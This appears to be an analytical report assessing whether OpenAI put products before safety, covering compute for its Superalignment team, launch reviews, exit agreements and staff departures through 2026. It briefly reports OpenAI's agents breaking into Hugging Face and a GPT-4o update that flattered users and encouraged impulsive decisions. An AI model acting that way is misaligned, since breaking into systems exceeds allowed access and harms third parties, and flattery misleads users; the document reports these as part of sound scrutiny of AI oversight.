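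OpenAI's leaders may also have preferred a different kind of safety work. Kahn read Altman and Brockman's joint reply to Leike as a shift towards testing models already in development and away from theoretical work on controlling future ones. If OpenAI's leaders already had that preference when they set budgets before May 2024, the team had low priority because they doubted its approach, and some of the chips it did not get might have gone to other safety work, though no published figures show whether they did.

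A general shortage would only partly excuse OpenAI. If Aschenbrenner was right about the pledge's purpose, it was meant for exactly the situation in which everyone wanted more chips than the company had. Treating the team like all the others would have been fair in an ordinary budget, but OpenAI had promised this work a fixed amount. The shortage also could not have come as a surprise, since Altman had been describing it to Nadella six months before the announcement.

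Even when compute is scarce, OpenAI's leaders can take it from a product if they think something else matters more. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from 2026, Brockman called the company "so compute bottlenecked" that it had to prune its work, and gave the cancellation of Sora, its video generator, as an example. He also said that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment", but he gave no figure, and he was talking about a model released two years after OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team.

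### What the team produced with the compute it had

The team still published substantial research. Its best-known work was the weak-to-strong generalisation paper of December 2023, which tested whether a weaker AI model could supervise a stronger one. The weaker model stood in for people, who may one day have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. Researchers can therefore use existing models to measure how well a stronger model learns from a less knowledgeable supervisor. Kahn describes the experiments as a success.

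The paper shows that OpenAI gave the team enough compute for serious experiments, at least for a time. It is weaker evidence about the period Leike described, because the team published it less than a month after the November crisis. The team must have done much of the work before the crisis, when, according to five of Kahn's six sources, access to compute was better.

One of Kahn's sources said that the lack of compute "stymied" the team's more ambitious ideas, but did not specify which ones. The stress test with misaligned models and early versions of the automated alignment researcher are likely candidates. But according to Leike, none of the team's methods was ready for large-scale use in mid-2023, and nobody has publicly named an experiment that was ready to run in early 2024 but didn't go ahead because the team was refused compute.

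## How models were reviewed for safety before release

Leike's second charge was that "safety culture and processes" had lost out to products. Culture is hard to measure, but anyone with the records can check whether a model went through its launch review. Few of those records are public, but there are several detailed public accounts of launches before Leike's thread, some given under oath, and of how OpenAI handled later launches.

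### Who could stop a release

In 2022 and 2023, the main safety check was the Deployment Safety Board, run jointly by OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and built its own products on OpenAI's models, so either company could release a new model. Both were supposed to get the board's approval first. Neither company appears to have published a list of the board's decisions, so outsiders know about it mostly from people who say that someone bypassed it.

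OpenAI added the Preparedness Framework in December 2023, a month after the November crisis. It covered only catastrophic risks and worked like this:

1. A preparedness team tested the model for four dangers: help with cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. It rated each as low, medium, high or critical.
2. The team rated the model again with its safeguards in place. OpenAI could release a model only if every rating was then medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if every rating was high or lower.
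3. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and made a recommendation.
4. Altman, as chief executive, or someone Altman had chosen, made the decision. OpenAI's board of directors could reverse it.

Under the framework, the people who ran the tests could not stop a release. They could report a bad result, and the written limits would make it awkward for Altman to go ahead, but only the directors could overrule him. The framework also set no minimum time for testing, so a team could comply in a week if it finished every test.

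The directors could only use their power if they knew what was happening. Helen Toner, one of the four who voted to dismiss Altman, said in a podcast in May 2024 that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Fortune (2024) quotes her saying that Altman could always find an "innocuous-sounding explanation" when directors raised a concern. OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, replied that an outside law firm's review had found that worries about product safety did not cause the dismissal. Both statements could be true, since Toner's complaint was that the directors could not trust what Altman told them, not that a particular product was dangerous.

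### Sworn evidence from the Musk trial

Some of the evidence about launch reviews comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft. Musk, also a co-founder of OpenAI, donated $38 million to it in its early years. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*, he claimed the money was meant for developing AI safely and that Altman and Brockman had betrayed this purpose by turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. The trial began in Oakland, California, on 28 April 2026.

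Musk's lawyers had good reason to look for skipped reviews. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that they said in their closing argument that Altman and Brockman had failed to prioritise safety as OpenAI's founding charter required. But Musk owned a competitor, xAI, and was asking for about $150 billion in damages. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt suggested in cross-examination that Musk worried more about safety whenever somebody else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

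The witnesses had interests of their own:

| Witness | How the jury heard the testimony | Role and interests |
|---|---|---|
| Mira Murati, former chief technology officer | By recorded video; Musk's lawyers cited it against Altman | Briefly replaced Altman in November 2023; now runs another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab |
| Rosie Campbell, former safety employee | Musk's side called her | Left at the end of 2024 after OpenAI dissolved her team |
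| Tasha McCauley, former director | By recorded video, during Musk's case | Voted to dismiss Altman and resigned after his return |
| David Schizer, law professor | Musk's side hired him as an expert | Charged $1,500 an hour and estimated his pay so far at $300,000 to $375,000 |
| Zico Kolter, director | OpenAI's side called him | Chairs the committee that oversees OpenAI's safety reviews |
| Sam Altman, chief executive | In person, questioned by both sides | Defendant |

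Trial witnesses can be prosecuted for lying and questioned by the other side, so their testimony deserves more weight than an anonymous quotation. But these witnesses were recalling events from two or three years earlier, and most had already taken a side in the November 2023 crisis.

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that Musk had filed his lawsuit against OpenAI too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding the same day and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

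The court never decided whether OpenAI had skipped a safety review, because the claims failed on timing. It might not have decided this even if Musk had sued earlier, because the claims against OpenAI were for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The judge refused to let Musk's side bring in evidence about human extinction. "This is not a trial on the safety of AI," she said, as quoted in Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*. The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI's launch reviews were adequate, and the testimony has to be judged separately.

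### The India test of late 2022

In late 2022, months before the public release of GPT-4, Microsoft tested an early version of the model on Bing users in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval.

The story became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to the New York Times. Microsoft first told the newspaper that the test had not used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. The India test is the best established of the cases because one of the two companies responsible for the review has admitted that it did not happen in time.

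It is less clear how much OpenAI is to blame. Microsoft ran the test, and OpenAI could fairly answer that it cannot control everything its partner does. The complaint against OpenAI's leaders is that they did not tell the board about the missed review. In a March 2025 account of Altman's dismissal, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's independent directors found out only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it during the meeting.

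The same account describes a second problem from that winter. Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. Altman may have misremembered or been misinformed. Either way, a director who had not asked for proof would have believed that two reviews had happened when they had not.

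Campbell said that the model used in India posed no great risk in itself. Her opinion counts in OpenAI's favour because she was a safety specialist testifying for Musk against the company. Still, the India test happened about 18 months before Leike's thread, so it supports his phrase "the past years" better than a complaint limited to the spring of 2024 would.

### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the board dismissed Altman. It was a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could read much longer documents. The Preparedness Framework did not exist yet, so the only question is whether OpenAI had to submit the model to the Deployment Safety Board.

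Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the board. Asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, citing The Verge's report from the trial). The Wall Street Journal had reported the same story a year earlier and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. The newspaper reported that Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who said he had not given that clearance.

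There is fairly good evidence that Altman told Murati that lawyers had cleared the model, and that they had not, because Murati was one of the two people in the conversation, swore to her account, and had reportedly asked the lawyer at the time. Her "no" also implies that Altman knew the statement was false, but he might instead have misunderstood something a lawyer had said.

The remaining claim is that OpenAI then released the model without a review. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo alleged this in court while questioning Schizer, Piedmont Exedra reports, but Schizer was there to give opinions about facts that Molo still had to prove. The judge reminded the jury that a lawyer's question is not evidence. Murati's answer about the lawyers does not settle the matter either, because she could still have sent the model to the board once she learned that there was no clearance. The board's records would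 show whether she did.

At the trial, Altman said he disagreed with his former colleagues' assessments of his honesty, according to Piedmont Exedra. KTVU reports that he regretted what he called misunderstandings and said of the directors, "I was not trying to deceive the Board." He did not explain in either answer where he got the idea that the lawyers had cleared the model.

OpenAI might reasonably have argued that no review was necessary. If the board had already approved GPT-4, and GPT-4 Turbo was mostly a cheaper way to deliver the same abilities, a second full review might have found little. Many companies exempt small updates from their heaviest checks. But a review process offers no protection if the chief executive can claim an exemption by citing legal advice that the lawyers never gave. Murati's decision to check whether they had given it was the safeguard that worked in this case.

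### One week of tests for GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which OpenAI presented four days before the thread, was a major new model and an early test of the Preparedness Framework. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had squeezed the framework's tests into a single week to meet a launch date set by its leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

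A member of the preparedness team, whom OpenAI made available to the Post, agreed that the schedule had been tight but said the team had done the necessary tests. This person also said the company was rethinking its approach. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether a week of testing was enough. OpenAI published its results in August 2024, three months after the launch. It rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion and low for the other three dangers, so its own rules allowed the release. OpenAI had also recruited more than 100 outside testers, whose work took much longer than a week.

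The Wall Street Journal gave a harsher account that September, reporting that staff had nine days for testing and worked 20-hour days without time to double-check their results. According to its sources, a later analysis found that the model had exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion. This contradicts the published rating of medium, which allowed a model to be released. An outsider can't tell which is right without the underlying data, but one would expect disagreement over a rating after launch if staff had no time to check their work beforehand.

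OpenAI also held back live conversation in GPT-4o's new voice, the feature that most needed new tests. It released the model for text and images first. In June 2024 it postponed the voice feature by another month, saying it wanted to improve the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content. This delay came after Leike's thread, when critics were watching OpenAI closely, but the company had already left the feature out of the May release.

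This case supports a narrower version of Leike's charge than the other two cases do. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke a rule of the framework. The evidence is that leaders chose the launch date first and testers had to fit their work into the time left. A review with a fixed deadline can still find problems, but reviewers know that a bad result will spoil a launch, and they have little time to investigate anything odd. Leike said safety processes had taken a "backseat", which describes this fairly well.

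### Releases that OpenAI delayed before the thread

Unlike in these three cases, OpenAI waited in several others, most clearly with GPT-4. OpenAI says it spent more than six months making the model safer after training it, and did not release it until March 2023. Microsoft's test in India took place during those months, so GPT-4 is evidence both of a long, careful review and of a failure to respect it.

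In March 2024, two months before Leike's thread, OpenAI announced Voice Engine, a system that could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. It declined to release the system widely because of the risk of misuse. The day after the thread, Altman and Brockman wrote that they were willing to delay releases, and Voice Engine was a recent example of OpenAI holding back a product for safety reasons.

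These examples show that OpenAI did not release everything as soon as it could, as the extreme version of the charge would have it. They are weaker evidence against the milder version. Voice Engine was a side product, so OpenAI gave up little by withholding it. GPT-4o was the model ChatGPT would run on, and OpenAI announced it the day before Google's annual developer conference. The pressure to cut a review short is greatest for a launch like that. And if GPT-4 got six months of review in 2022 and 2023 while GPT-4o got a week or so in 2024, the comparison fits Leike's claim that safety had become a lower priority over time.

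The comparison is not quite fair, because the six months covered all the safety work on GPT-4, including further training to make it refuse harmful requests, while the week covered only the framework's tests of catastrophic risks. GPT-4o was also only modestly better than GPT-4 at working with text, so OpenAI already knew a lot about what it could do. A fair comparison would use the number of days between when testers received the finished model and when OpenAI decided to launch it, but OpenAI has not published that number for either model.

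### A skipped review and a harmful release

None of the three early cases led to a known disaster, so OpenAI's defenders can reasonably ask how much a missed review matters if the model turned out to be harmless.

Safety reviews matter because nobody knows their results in advance. If one new model in twenty has a serious hidden fault, a company that skips every review will still release a safe model nineteen times out of twenty. After each harmless release, its managers will have a little more reason to think that the review was a waste of time, even though the safety of one model is little evidence that the company would have caught a fault in another.

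Schizer told the jury much the same thing. He said that if Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and falsely told others that it didn't need one, a nonprofit's board could not accept that conduct, even if the model was safe. His opinion depends on facts that Molo did not get a ruling on. Musk was also paying him for it, though that does not affect the reasoning. His opinion is compatible with Campbell's view that the India model posed no great risk, because she was judging the model and he was judging how executives should behave.

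A model can also go through its reviews and still do harm. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI later said that the update had passed its usual checks. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because the measurements and a trial with users looked good. It had completed its review process but given too little weight to the testers' judgement, and it promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch in future.

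### Shorter tests after the thread

OpenAI's actions after Leike criticized the company on 17 May 2024 can show whether the pattern he described continued, but they cannot show that he was right at the time.

OpenAI apparently did put products before safety in the time it allowed for testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the testing, reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models, when they had previously had several months. One of the eight, who had tested GPT-4, said that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. For o3, a model designed to reason at length before answering, some testers had less than a week. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI often ran its tests on earlier versions of a model than the one it released.

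OpenAI answered that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can save a great deal of time on standard questions, since a computer can put thousands of them to a model overnight. It helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to write a question about, which are the ones the GPT-4 tester said took two months to find. Competition probably mattered too, since by 2025 several companies were releasing strong models every few months.

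### The new committee and its power to delay

Less than two weeks after Leike's thread, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman, Fortune (2024) reports. At first the committee could only make recommendations. In September 2024 Altman left it and Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chairman. From then on, according to Fortune (2024), it could supervise the evaluation of new models and delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

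This filled the gap in the 2023 rules, under which only the full board could overrule the chief executive. The committee is not fully independent of OpenAI, since all its members also sit on the company's board. For more than a year, outsiders could not tell whether it had ever used its power. When O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, he declined to answer because the committee's proceedings were confidential.

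Kolter gave more detail when he testified at the trial in May 2026. He said he had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a release, The Verge reported. According to KTVU, he also told the jury, "It has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety," and estimated that about 200 people at the company work on safety.

Kolter's testimony is the best direct evidence that somebody other than Altman can now interrupt a launch. It doesn't cover the period Leike described, because Kolter joined the board only in August 2024. The committee's two requests for a delay show that it does more than approve what it is given, but they also mean that OpenAI's managers were twice ready to release a model before the committee thought they should. It is hard to judge whether two requests in about 20 months is many or few without knowing how many launches the committee examined, how long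 a delay it wanted, and what OpenAI changed as a result.

OpenAI announced a more visible delay in August 2026. It said it would slow work on Astra, then an unreleased model, because its internal tests "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It cited its Preparedness Framework, which required the right safeguards to be in place before work continued at full speed. Astra was to be one of OpenAI's most important products, so this delay was much more costly than holding back Voice Engine. The announcement came soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when regulators and the public were paying unusual attention. OpenAI said Astra played no part in the break-in.

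## Whether safety culture weakened

Launch reviews cover only half of Leike's second charge. A company can run every planned test and still have staff who keep quiet about problems, or managers who stop listening when a release is near. Outsiders can't observe these habits directly. The nuclear industry faced the same problem decades ago, and its approach works fairly well for OpenAI too.

### A standard from the nuclear industry

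Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in their report on the 1986 reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Others used the term loosely, so the advisers defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). They defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in an organisation and its people, which ensure that safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority. The definition was originally for nuclear plants, but by 2016 the agency had widened the wording to protection and safety in general, according to ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019).

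Leike alleged a decline, but the IAEA's definition only sets a standard. OpenAI could have fallen short of that standard from the start, in which case Leike was right that safety did not come first but wrong that it had slipped. A culture can also become inadequate without changing, if the technology gets more dangerous and requires more attention to safety.

The advisers expected every organisation to answer that it already did all this. So they looked for visible signs of the attitudes underneath. An outsider can check at least four of them at an AI company, though none completely:

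| Sign | What the IAEA's advisers looked for | Where it might show at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can raise concerns without penalty | People report their own mistakes, and punishments do not encourage them to hide errors | Exit agreements, dismissals, whether critics give their names |
| Concerns change decisions | Managers respond to questions, and reviews lead to strong corrections | Budgets, delayed launches, replies to complaints |
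| Leaders reward safety | Incentives do not depend on output alone, and managers put safety before production when the two conflict | Pay, promotions, what leaders talk about |
| Experienced safety staff stay | Enough experienced people to work "without undue haste or pressure" | Departures and hires |

A nuclear plant makes one product by a well-understood method and answers to a regulator, whereas OpenAI was inventing its product as it went along and no regulator supervised it in the same way. But the advisers also wrote for research and design organisations, and none of the four signs is specific to reactors.

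### Exit agreements and the fear of speaking

On 17 May 2024, the day of the thread, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the promise could lose vested equity, often worth millions of dollars.

Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Four days later Vox published company documents from 2023, bearing Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. They also let the company exclude former employees from share sales, which were the main way to sell OpenAI shares because they did not trade on any exchange.

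Chief executives sign many documents, so the signature doesn't prove that Altman knew. But in a declaration filed in Musk's lawsuit in April 2025, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, accused Altman of lying to staff about how much he had known. Markov worked for a competitor, but he told Fortune (2025) that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

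On 23 May 2024 OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from a clause, made public six days earlier, in which they promised not to criticise the company, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

By the first sign, OpenAI did badly until late May 2024. The threat of losing most of their wealth strongly discourages people from giving warnings. But the clause is poor evidence of a decline because it was at least a year old. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had also barred criticism, though it had not threatened vested equity.

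The agreements gave people who left before May 2024 a strong financial reason to say nothing, so we can infer little from their silence about what they thought. The burst of criticism that summer may have been complaints that had built up over years.

Some people did face consequences for speaking, or expected to. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and left in April 2024, refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement and expected to lose about $1.7 million in equity, according to the New York Times. He was able to keep it after OpenAI reversed its policy in May. Leopold Aschenbrenner told Patel that he received a formal warning in 2023 after sending directors a memo about weak security, and that OpenAI named the memo as a major reason when it dismissed him. OpenAI's stated reason was that he had leaked information. He had shared a document on safety preparations with three outside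 researchers, after removing what he considered sensitive. OpenAI denied that it dismissed him for raising concerns.

### The right-to-warn letter

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They argued that the companies knew far more than the public about the risks of their systems and had little obligation to share what they knew. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, so they did not cover much of what worried the signatories.

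They wanted AI companies to accept four principles:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no financial retaliation for it
- an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body
- a culture in which staff may criticise openly, provided they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who go public after other channels have failed

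OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline. The hotline did give people a way to raise concerns, but those concerns went to the company, which is why the signatories had also asked for an independent body to receive them.

All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. They still did not want their managers to know who they were, even though OpenAI had dropped the equity threat twelve days earlier. They may have been overcautious, but a safety culture depends as much on what staff expect to happen to them as on what managers intend. Four is also very few for a company of that size.

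### Leike's complaints inside the company

The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Leike had raised his complaint privately before making it public, writing to board members while still at OpenAI that the company was putting product and revenue first, capabilities and research second, and alignment and safety third.

This message is useful evidence because Leike had no public audience to impress when he wrote it, so he is unlikely to have invented the dispute about priorities to explain his exit. If he sent it before the November 2023 crisis, it would also show that the priorities he objected to were already in place and did not result from Altman's return. Whenever he sent it, the message comes from Leike himself, so it does not independently corroborate his claim.

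It is harder to say whether concerns changed decisions. Leike's complaints about compute apparently did not get his team more of it. OpenAI changed its exit agreements, but only after reporters had published them. It also held back some products, such as its voice-copying system, over safety concerns.

Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that the communications and lobbying departments had more and more influence over what was appropriate to publish. If so, concerns could fail to change decisions because few people got to read them. Kokotajlo did not name a paper that OpenAI had blocked, and any company will want some say over what its researchers publish. A list of the papers staff submitted for approval, with the outcomes, would show whether work on AGI risk fared worse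 than other work.

### What leaders rewarded

OpenAI has not published how it decides bonuses and promotions, so evidence about rewards comes mostly from what former staff noticed. One of them, Rosie Campbell, testified to the jury in Musk's lawsuit that when she joined in 2021, OpenAI was a research organisation where people commonly talked about AGI and safety. "Over time it became more like a product-focused organization," she said, as quoted in TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

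Campbell worked through both periods and compares them directly, which sets this account apart from most of the evidence. The comparison matches Leike's phrase "over the past years". According to Piedmont Exedra, Campbell also worried that the directors who joined after the November 2023 crisis lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

Under cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that building AGI probably required a lot of money, and that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI. Asked about computing power, she accepted that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

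The first concession matters most. If AGI research needs billions of dollars and products earn them, a company that talks more about products may be doing so to fund its mission. More products can also mean more safety work, since somebody has to test them and watch for abuse. The comparison with xAI matters less, because OpenAI could have a stronger safety culture than xAI even if its own had weakened.

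Campbell was not a neutral observer. A year before the trial, she and eleven other former employees had joined a court filing against OpenAI's plan to restructure. But her testimony was restrained, and she had signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return in November 2023. She told the jury she had feared that OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Her explanation is a reason not to treat the letter, which nearly everyone signed, as evidence of confidence in how Altman handled safety.

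Former director Tasha McCauley said in recorded testimony that the board had heard of a "toxic culture" in which other people were copying Altman's dishonesty. Her account was secondhand, and Altman disputes that he was dishonest. If the account is true, such dishonesty would matter for safety even in departments that don't work on safety, because a review only works when people report results accurately.

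The IAEA's advisers warned against incentives based on production alone. At OpenAI, equity is the only reward that outsiders know something about. Many employees, including safety researchers, own a stake whose value rises with the company's commercial success. A disaster would reduce that value, so equity also gives them some reason to care about safety. But delaying a launch can lower the stake's value this year, while the disaster the delay is meant to prevent might never have happened anyway.

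### Kokotajlo's count of AGI safety staff

In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI had employed about 30 people to work on AGI safety, and that about 16 were left. He did not think the others had coordinated their departures. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said.

Goldman names ten people who had gone: Leike, Sutskever, Schulman, Markov and six other researchers. Adding Kokotajlo and the three who had left the Superalignment team earlier (Saunders, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov) makes 14, which matches the drop from 30 to 16. Kokotajlo did not publish a list, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the number is about right. If these are the 14 people he counted, two of them did not give up, because OpenAI dismissed them.

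Losing nearly half of a specialist group within months is a lot, but AI researchers change jobs often because competitors offer very high pay. OpenAI has not published how many people left its other research teams in 2024. If those teams had also lost a third of their staff, the safety group's losses would look much less unusual.

The figure also depends on what counts as AGI safety. Kokotajlo acknowledged that some of the remaining staff had moved to other teams, where they could continue similar projects, and that OpenAI had other people working on the safety of its current models. His count therefore measures the decline of one community inside the company, Leike's own, which arguably knew the most about the problem he was worried about.

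Schulman's departure shows how misleading it can be to count every departure as a vote of no confidence. OpenAI put him in charge of alignment research when Leike left, and less than three months later he moved to Anthropic. He wrote on X that a lack of support for alignment research was not why he was leaving, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in it. As a co-founder, Schulman had reasons to be polite about the company, but Leike had most of the same reasons and still criticized it.

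In 2024, some prominent AI researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, considered fears about AGI overblown. On that view, a smaller AGI safety group would have been no great loss. OpenAI could not easily defend itself with that argument, because its own mission was to build AGI and make it safe.

### Who spoke and who stayed silent

Most of the evidence about OpenAI's culture comes from people who left, and they are not a random sample of employees. Employees who thought safety was going well had less reason to leave or to talk to reporters. At the time of the right-to-warn letter, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described most employees as apparently content and jobs at OpenAI as highly sought after.

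People who stay are not a random sample either. They hold equity and depend on their managers for promotion, and many joined after the events in question. Kokotajlo thought incentives shaped the majority's view of what was reasonable at OpenAI, and that it was no surprise if people at a company concluded that humanity would benefit from their company winning the race to AGI.

How representative the critics are depends on the comparison group. Fourteen people were less than 2% of the roughly 770 employees at the time of the November crisis, but almost half of those who worked on AGI safety. It would be worrying if half of a nuclear plant's reactor safety engineers quit, even if the rest of the staff were happy. The views of the other half would matter too, and at OpenAI hardly any of them have said what they think.

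Repetition makes the evidence look larger than it is. In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published a long compilation called *The OpenAI Files*. Nolan (2025) pointed out in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that much of its content had already appeared in the press. Leike's sentence about shiny products appears in the compilation and in a large share of the articles about OpenAI's safety culture since May 2024, but it is still one person's statement.

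An anonymous staff survey would help more than further interviews, but OpenAI has not published one. The IAEA's advisers suggested questions that would need little rewriting for an AI company, such as whether people follow procedures strictly even when quicker methods are available, and whether managers and colleagues respect a good attitude to safety. Answers from 2021, 2024 and 2026, with the safety teams shown separately, would nearly settle whether the culture weakened.

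### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, raised the same complaint in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026 explaining his resignation. He had spent three and a half years at the company and produced the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

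Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working and said they tried to make good choices. But as OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next", he wrote, "it is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed." *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the passage. Leike had written something very similar 29 months earlier. Robinson was also well placed to see the problem, because the person who writes up the tests for a launch sees how much time there was to do them.

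He did not describe the same decline. He said OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", which means releasing something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. He argued that this stops working as AI becomes more capable, and gave the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as an example. On this view, OpenAI's habits may not have changed much, but they no longer suit a company that has gone from a chatbot to swarms of autonomous agents. By the IAEA's definition that is still a failure of safety culture, because safety no longer gets the attention the danger warrants.

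Robinson proposed copying the layers of backup and slow planning used at nuclear plants and busy airports, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. He did not think new rules alone would be enough.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring of models, and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. OpenAI had cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra that same week after the model failed its safety tests, which is some evidence for the last claim and shows that the company did not care only about launches. Robinson might answer that a company with enough care would have found the problem long before launch week.

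He must have joined around spring 2023, so he was there for the November crisis and Leike's exit, and he stayed for more than two years afterwards. He evidently did not find the conditions of May 2024 bad enough to make him leave. He may have hoped to improve them from inside, or the stakes may have seemed lower to him then.

### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

Robinson chose to leave, but at about the same time OpenAI dismissed three other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Their case bears on whether staff can speak safely. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) had reported the dismissals by 2 October.

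The three then wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and published the letter. On 9 October OpenAI defended the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust". It said the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company gave no further details.

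Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave a separate account of each case:

- **Korbak** was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI told him that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job, he replied.
- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can still follow a model's reasoning well enough to catch bad behaviour. The letter's account is that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed that OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.
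- **Wang** had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, and it failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

They also denied leaking a story to the technology news site The Information about new AI designs that are harder to monitor. They had heard rumours about a board memo but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

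The two sides contradict each other most plainly on whether OpenAI's policies were clear. OpenAI says they were. The three wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was developing its policies "in real time". Anyone who had the written policies from August and September 2026 and the messages Korbak and Balesni sent could check this. It would also help to know whether other employees had shared similar material with outsiders and kept their jobs.

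If OpenAI is right, the dismissals are weak evidence about its safety culture. A company that can't keep secrets will struggle to protect its models from theft, and the IAEA's advisers accepted that managers must discipline people for gross negligence. The advisers also warned against punishing people in ways that encourage them to hide errors. If Wang's account is complete, she lost her job over a mistake she had reported herself, which is the kind of punishment they warned against. But OpenAI has not given its version of her case and may know something she left out.

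An unexplained dismissal can frighten people even if it was justified. Staff who work with METR now know that colleagues lost their jobs over sensitive information, but not which information or what they should have done differently. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

They also feared that OpenAI would use their case as a pretext to break its September promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Instead, in mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, including METR. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information from what they publish.

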